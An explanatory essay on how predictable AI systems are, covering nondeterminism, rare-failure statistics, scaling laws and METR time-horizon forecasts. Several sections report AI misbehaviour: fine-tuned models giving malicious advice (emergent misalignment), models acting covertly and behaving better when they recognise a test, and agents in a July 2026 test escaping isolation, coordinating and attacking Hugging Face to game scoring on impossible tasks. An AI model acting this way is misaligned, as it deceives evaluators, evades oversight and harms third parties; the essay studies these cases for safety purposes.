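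A model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the token with the highest score instead of picking one at random. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A chip running a model adds a huge number of such values, and the order can depend on how many other users' requests it is handling. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the group made the order of the additions independent of the other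 requests, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Rounding errors matter less in a language model than they did in Lorenz's weather model, where they always grew. Slightly different scores usually produce the same text, because the same token still ranks highest.

Users also word the same request in different ways, and small changes in wording or layout can alter the result. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and one model's accuracy on a task varied by up to 76 percentage points. That was an extreme case, and the model is now old.

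Determinism therefore guarantees only that the same input, processed in the same way, gives the same output. As with the Game of Life, people usually have to run the system to find out what it will do with a new input.

Running it is easy, however, which is the main advantage AI researchers have over people who study weather or organisms. A forecaster cannot rerun last Thursday's weather with one cloud removed. Lenski can restart evolution from frozen bacteria, but not from an exact copy of a flask. A developer can copy a network exactly, run it 1,000 times from the same starting point, change one word and compare the results. The developer can also read and alter every number inside the network, which nobody can do with a brain, although understanding the numbers is much harder than reading them. The advantage shrinks when an agent acts in the world, because the developer cannot also copy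 the customers it deals with.

### One dangerous answer in a million

Even cheap testing can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. The probability that 10,000 test queries produce no dangerous answer is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

Yet the company should expect about 1,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses. If 10,000 independent tests produce no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 (ln 20 divided by the number of tests). A rate just under that limit would mean almost 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion, at the same confidence level, would take about three billion tests without a failure.

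In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that a test query will produce the behaviour, rather than recording whether it did so once. A single test can miss the behaviour, since a chatbot may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Much of the danger comes from the few queries whose p is much higher than the rest, so they study how the highest p grows with the number of queries.

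They first convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They then use the theory of extreme values, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. It suggests that among the highest scores

ln(fraction of queries that score above ψ) = b − aψ,

where a and b are constants. Setting the fraction to 1/n gives the score that about one query in n exceeds:

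ψ_n = (b + ln n)/a.

The method finds a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extends the line to the number of queries expected in real use. −ln p therefore shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in n. Suppose one test query in 100 has a p above 1 in 22,000, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1 in 3,000. Then −ln p falls from 10 to 8, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.8. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 5.1, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about once in 170 attempts.

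Jones and colleagues tested this on models from the AI company Anthropic, using requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests, their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. The average error in those forecasts, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some were far off. But only 34 per cent were too low, compared with 72 per cent for another method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

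The forecasts also cover the total risk from many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the probability of at least one dangerous answer is 63 per cent.

This method accounts for the difference in scale between testing and use, but not for distribution shift. Jones and colleagues assumed that queries in real use would resemble the test queries, and they did not study users who adjust their requests after seeing the answers. Someone who searches for weaknesses, as KataGo's attackers did, will find queries that the straight line does not describe. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, so a forecast for billions of uses would have to extend the line much further. Testers also have to know which behaviour to look for.

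### How training on bad code produced malicious advice

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a behaviour that few people would have thought to look for. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, while the original model gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on those examples did not give malicious answers, although the code was just as insecure.

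Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when they trained another model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers without showing it examples of them.

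To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the activity inside a model into features that people can often interpret. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training, tested the 1,000 that seemed most promising, and identified ten that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Because bad code is more likely to come from a villain, training on it would strengthen the villainous characters and so bring out their other behaviour as well.

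Later studies support the claim that the villain persona existed in the model before harmful fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. By strengthening single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the persona structure from a model before any harmful fine-tuning.

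Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, more cautiously suggest that the persona account may describe a high-level correlation rather than a mechanism. They point out that further training can also overwrite what a model learned in its earlier safety training. They used the model's internal activity as it processed each question, before the harmful fine-tuning, to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. Their predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how badly it answered.

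Emergent misalignment surprised people even though, unlike a one-in-a-million answer, it was common once somebody looked. People were wrong about what the training examples would teach, which is closer to structural model error than to bad luck. Such errors can be corrected. When 5 per cent of the examples were bad, Wang and colleagues could already see the toxic persona feature rising, although their tests of the model's answers found no misalignment. Malicious answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health-advice examples were bad, or 75 per cent of the code examples. Fewer than 200 good examples removed almost all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew which behaviour to look for.

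### Consistent errors and scattered ones

How well people can predict a system's errors also depends on whether it makes the same ones each time. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4. So does a model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, but its errors are harder to anticipate. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two cases with the formula

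error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the distance from the average answer to the right one, and variance measures the spread of the answers around their average. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

Hägele and colleagues gave each question to a model at least 30 times, with new random choices each time. The tests included science questions and software repairs, and the models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, but this does not fully explain the result. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning, the answers with more reasoning were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger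 models in one family were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more coherent and perhaps less so, but that trend was noisy.

Random variation prevents trajectory prediction of a single answer, but people can still estimate how often each answer will occur, as forecasters do with an ensemble. They can also reduce the variation by averaging E separate answers to the same question, which divides the variance by E. Averaging is of little use when an agent takes actions that cannot be reversed, such as deleting a customer's files.

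Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only for certain tasks. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training had not rewarded anything very different from what was intended, so consistent errors were unlikely. Incoherence is also measured as a share of total error, so it can rise while total error falls.

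### Models that recognise a test

A test can change what an AI model does. This reflexivity undermines the advantage of being able to rerun a system. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a study that Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, carried out with OpenAI. They tested models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the models' developers did not intend. According to a post of the same title on the forum LessWrong, they used 26 tests of covert actions such as lying and sabotage.

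To reduce scheming, the researchers also trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against it before acting. OpenAI reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. However, both companies warn that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the results. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that this recognition was causally linked to lower rates of scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised that they were being tested.

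Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly 4 per cent of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. The rate measured in testing will be 0.4 per cent, while the rate in ordinary use, where the model seldom suspects a test, will be close to 4 per cent. Running the same tests a million more times would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in ordinary use. Nobody knows how large this difference is for o3.

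In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Investigators could find that code because someone had written it. A language model's ability to recognise tests comes from training, and researchers look for it mainly in the reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI says its results depend on being able to read and trust that reasoning.

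### The agents of July 2026

Testing agents one at a time also leaves out what they may do together. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what happened in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked.

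The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. METR found that this often happened because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent became a coordinator, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments. This is emergence in the ordinary sense, and a test of a single agent could not have measured it. Standard statistical bounds would not have helped, because they assume agents fail independently. These agents were copies of a few models and read each other's messages, so their failures were linked.

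Hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same unintended aim. This fits poorly with the expectation that AI failures will be scattered accidents, but one incident cannot show how common such coordination is.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and relied on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" to analyse much of the material. A small part of the communication was missing from their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Even so, the transcripts gave them a detailed record of how individual agents reasoned about joining in, which investigators of a human conspiracy rarely get.

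### Can anyone guarantee that an AI system is safe?

Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggests that Landgrebe and Smith's arguments show that AI cannot be made reliably safe, rather than that AI is impossible. On this reading, intelligent systems are so complex that they "will forever defy attempts at formal safety guarantees". The reviewer offers this as a provocative reading and does not argue for it in detail.

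A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will never do some precisely defined thing. A network with fixed weights follows explicit equations, so such proofs are possible in principle, and researchers have produced them for small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 300-unit networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. For example, they proved that within stated ranges of distance and speed, a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

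Large language models have billions of weights and are currently far too large for such methods. Even with unlimited computing, a proof that a model never gives harmful answers would need a mathematical definition of a harmful answer. Nobody can provide one in the way that distances and angles define a near-collision, because the same answer may help one reader and endanger another. For an agent, the proof would also need a model of everything its tools can affect. The reviewer is therefore probably right about a general guarantee of good behaviour, though the evidence doesn't support "forever".

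Narrower guarantees are more realistic. Engineers can prove that the software around an agent will not release a payment above £100 without a person's approval, whatever the agent does. The July incident shows where such proofs can fail. A proof that agents cannot communicate holds only for the channels the engineers modelled.

Without a general proof, developers must combine partial methods. Test results give statistical bounds on failure rates, but only for behaviour that testers know how to recognise and for inputs like those in the tests. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, can reveal a change before it affects any answers, as the toxic persona feature did. But Wang and colleagues do not know how well their method would find a new kind of misbehaviour.

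Releasing a system in stages makes the evidence more relevant, because the inputs come from real users. If the first million answers contain no serious failure, and failures occur independently, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such failures is below about 3 in a million. The next stage can expose rarer failures while the developer can still withdraw the system. A developer that has published the weights can no longer do so, because other people have copies.

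Monitoring continues the testing while the system is in use. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest p found so far to gauge how close a system is to producing some unwanted behaviour. Like cruise control, monitoring doesn't need a long forecast, provided that the correction comes faster than the harm. There may be little time to make that correction. In July, more than 50 agents joined the main channel within a few hours of the first message, and the attack on Hugging Face began about three days later.

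In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) treat AI systems, their training and their surroundings together as complex systems, with feedback loops and failures that spread. For example, an algorithm that predicts house prices can influence the prices it later has to predict. They recommend that regulators be able to act early and on a large scale, sometimes before the evidence is complete, and revise their rules as information arrives. Their model is epidemic control, where closing borders works best while little is known about the disease. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) also argues that governing AI resembles problems people have already faced in public health, ecosystems and economies, but adds that the lessons need to be adapted.

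The case for early action depends on how the harm grows. If a failure spreads so that the damage doubles every week, waiting five weeks for better evidence makes it 32 times as large. If the damage is the same each week, as when a chatbot keeps giving a few users bad recipes, the same delay adds only five weeks' worth. Kolt and colleagues therefore consider how connected an AI system is to other systems central. A regulator can often establish this before anyone can predict what the system will do, for instance by checking whether it has access to a power grid or a payment network.

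## Can the growth of AI capabilities be forecast from trends?

A regulator who has to act early needs to know what next year's AI systems will be able to do. Forecasters mostly try to predict this by extending past trends. Some trends relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, while others relate it only to the date. Forecasts based on resources have worked well for training loss, but training loss is only loosely related to useful ability.

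### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.94), or 14 per cent, as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

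loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody's next word is fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as it reads more. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

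1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Training a network with N weights on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed computing budget a larger network must be trained on less text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used a scaling law to advise developers with ten times the budget to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, on the same budget as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0. The largest model used to fit Hoffmann's formula had only 16 billion weights, so the prediction that Chinchilla would outperform Gopher was a real forecast.

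The constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

which gives 1.97 for Chinchilla. The two results differ by only 0.03, but they imply different futures. Under the published constants, unlimited weights and text could lower Chinchilla's loss by a further 0.25. Under the corrected ones, the most they could gain is 0.16. The original fit also implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio that Chinchilla actually had. The advice to use 20 has held up since. *Evaluating the Robustness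 of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found inconsistencies of up to 15 per cent in the original counts of weights, and they made no meaningful difference to it.

The best ratio still depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for Gopher's budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' methods recommend 40 billion weights with one dataset and 73 billion with another. The best ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget, but a company that will answer billions of queries saves money by training a smaller network for longer. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) therefore analyses ratios far above 20.

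More importantly, the formula covers only the initial training on text. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that recent gains had come largely without larger training runs. Developers had instead improved models' reasoning after the initial training by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers.

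### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Even if we could forecast a model's loss perfectly, we still wouldn't know what the model could do. Suppose it must get all ten steps of a task right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the model completes the task with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.1 per cent when p is 0.5, 11 per cent when p is 0.8 and 60 per cent when p is 0.95. Someone who gave the weakest of these models 100 attempts would have a 91 per cent chance of seeing no successes, and might conclude that it lacked the ability.

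Jason Wei and colleagues at Google drew attention to such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. According to *Emergence* (2025), they listed 137 examples. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. When they scored the same outputs with partial credit, or used enough test questions to detect rare successes, most of the improvement looked smooth. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

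The reply does not account for every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a Chinese exam at intermediate points in training. Performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct choice instead of counting right answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's graphs still show breaks, for example in modular arithmetic. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures in small models.

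Forecasters have to handle the two kinds of jump differently. Where harsh scoring hides steady progress, testers can measure each step separately and calculate when models will start to complete the whole task, although a customer who needs all ten steps done isn't helped by a model that completes only some of them. A jump that depends on a threshold in the loss is harder to anticipate. Developers may be able to use the scaling law to predict when their next model will reach a given loss, but they learn which loss an ability requires only after some model has reached it.

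### METR's time horizon

Trends over time avoid some of these problems by measuring finished tasks. The best known is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks in programming and related fields, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve of roughly the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s),

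where t is the time a person needs and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty and not how long the model works, since a model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and the estimate came to depend heavily on where the trend line starts:

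| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The forecast depends heavily on which of METR's three growth rates is used. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of November 2025, at 320 minutes. Two years of growth at the slowest rate would bring that to about 70 hours, and at the fastest to about 1,570 hours, or nine months of full-time work. The measured growth rate also depends on the tasks used. For models since 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones, though the two sets of models were not quite identical.

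The longest horizons are the least certain, because to estimate a model's ability METR needs tasks the model can't do as well as tasks it can. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026 METR warned on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

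In November METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and still found exponential growth. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a time horizon of about one working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months, but these figures come second-hand from The Information.

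A 50 per cent horizon is also a poor guide to dependable work. In an earlier version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues reported that horizons at 80 per cent success were about five times shorter. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50 per cent horizon, and the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of h. The measured gap is larger, perhaps because tasks differ in more than length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

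### One index for many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers more ground by combining many benchmarks. Its method treats a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − d))),

where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link them.

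Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. The change came roughly when reasoning models appeared. Its later estimate is 14 points a year from September 2024 onwards, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, growth has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

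The index has risen in a straight line while METR's horizon has risen exponentially, but the two agree fairly well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. Whether AI progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends partly on the scale used. Epoch AI calls an extension of its trend a "naive forecast".

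### Benchmarks and real work

Both trends come mostly from tasks that a computer can mark, but people also do many tasks that a computer can't mark. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so artificial, and its sample of human testers so small and biased, that the graph is almost no evidence about wider automation. I think it is better evidence than that, because a model that can't complete a tidy programming task is unlikely to manage an untidy one. But there is a large gap between doing well on tidy tasks and doing well on untidy ones. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

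Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI estimated in its *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent. The type of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

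Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend gave figures 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference comes from the definition of task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Employees may also give better agents harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. His comparison is good evidence against treating METR's hours as hours of a researcher's job, but weaker evidence that progress is slow, because OpenAI's success rates rose quickly.

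### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have made errors in both directions. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 per cent. Chinchilla beat that figure in March 2022, 15 months early. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she considered this much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If the figure of one working week is right, the result was close to the top of her range, so the range was more accurate than her central estimate.

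Ryan Greenblatt (2025), by contrast, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought models might plausibly reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a time horizon of a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was also too fast on this measure. According to Naam, it projected that by late 2026 AI systems would complete tasks that take people months.

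Forecasts for the longer term differ by decades. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of experts and people with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Leaders of the AI Futures Project expect much faster change. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead assumed that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

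Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions. The institute's definition requires an AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while the AI Futures Project focuses on when AI can take over AI research. The main dispute is whether progress on tasks that computers can mark will carry over to tasks that require judgement, and whether AI will speed up its own development, and existing trend lines can't settle either question.

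### When AI does AI research

If AI systems help to build their successors, the trend can change its own slope. Suppose the first doubling of some capability takes four months and each later doubling takes 5 per cent less time. The total time for all the doublings is

4 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 4/0.05 = 80 months,

so the formula reaches infinity in under seven years. This is the same kind of sum that limits Lorenz's weather forecasts. Nothing real grows without limit, but the calculation shows how much depends on a small change. If each doubling instead takes 5 per cent longer, growth slows for ever. Yet the first five doublings take 18 months in one case and 22 in the other. A difference of four months is very hard to see in data where one model's horizon may be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR makes a similar point about an eventual slowdown, because the early part of an S-shaped curve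 looks just like an exponential.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, as Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. This surprised several forecasters. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz puts the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario that overestimated how fast task lengths would grow.

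Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent, since Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. In July 2026 The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that METR gave six models up to $10,000 per attempt to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved on that by only about 1 and 1.5 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement by a person cost roughly $2,500, so the models were not clearly better value than people. Newer models may do better, and further gains are hard to find on a task that experts have already optimised so thoroughly.

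### Trends that depend on people

A climate projection rests on the conservation of energy, but no comparable law requires an AI time horizon to double. Lenski's fitness curve is a closer parallel because it is also a formula fitted to past results, though his team kept the flasks and the food the same for decades. AI companies change the methods, budgets and tests every few months. A scaling law makes a prediction for stated values of N and D, much as a climate projection does for a stated path of emissions. A trend over time leaves such conditions unstated. It reflects past growth in spending, and it would bend if investors withdrew or governments restricted the supply of chips.

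Forecasts can also affect progress, because people act on them. The 2020 scaling law mistakenly favoured very large networks, and developers built them, which slowed progress until the 2022 law corrected the mistake. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) notes that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, close to the ratio implied by the 2020 law. It estimates that following the 2022 law instead would reach the same loss with a quarter of the computing at PaLM's scale.

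METR's chart may have a similar influence. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies compete for the longest time horizon, and that investors have paid for data centres and chips in the hope that the line will keep rising. It compares the chart to Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. If investors provide the money because they expect the trend to continue, their expectation helps to sustain it.

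Developers can also slow the trend in response to forecasts and signs of danger. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI moved researchers towards safety, and their documented working weeks on safety grew by 77 per cent between January and September. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company wrote that it had also paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. If every developer paused for two weeks while time horizons were doubling every four months, horizons would be about 8 per cent shorter than otherwise, a difference far too small to see in METR's data. A six-month pause would leave them at about a third of their expected length.

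Public charts of AI capabilities include only the models that outsiders can test. If a company keeps training better models but doesn't release them, the measured trend flattens while the real one continues, and a forecaster who watches only public models could mistake this for a slowdown in progress. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku model, a document about its abilities and risks, put the company's acceleration at about 1.7 times. METR's newer estimate, which includes recent internal models, is about 1.9 times.
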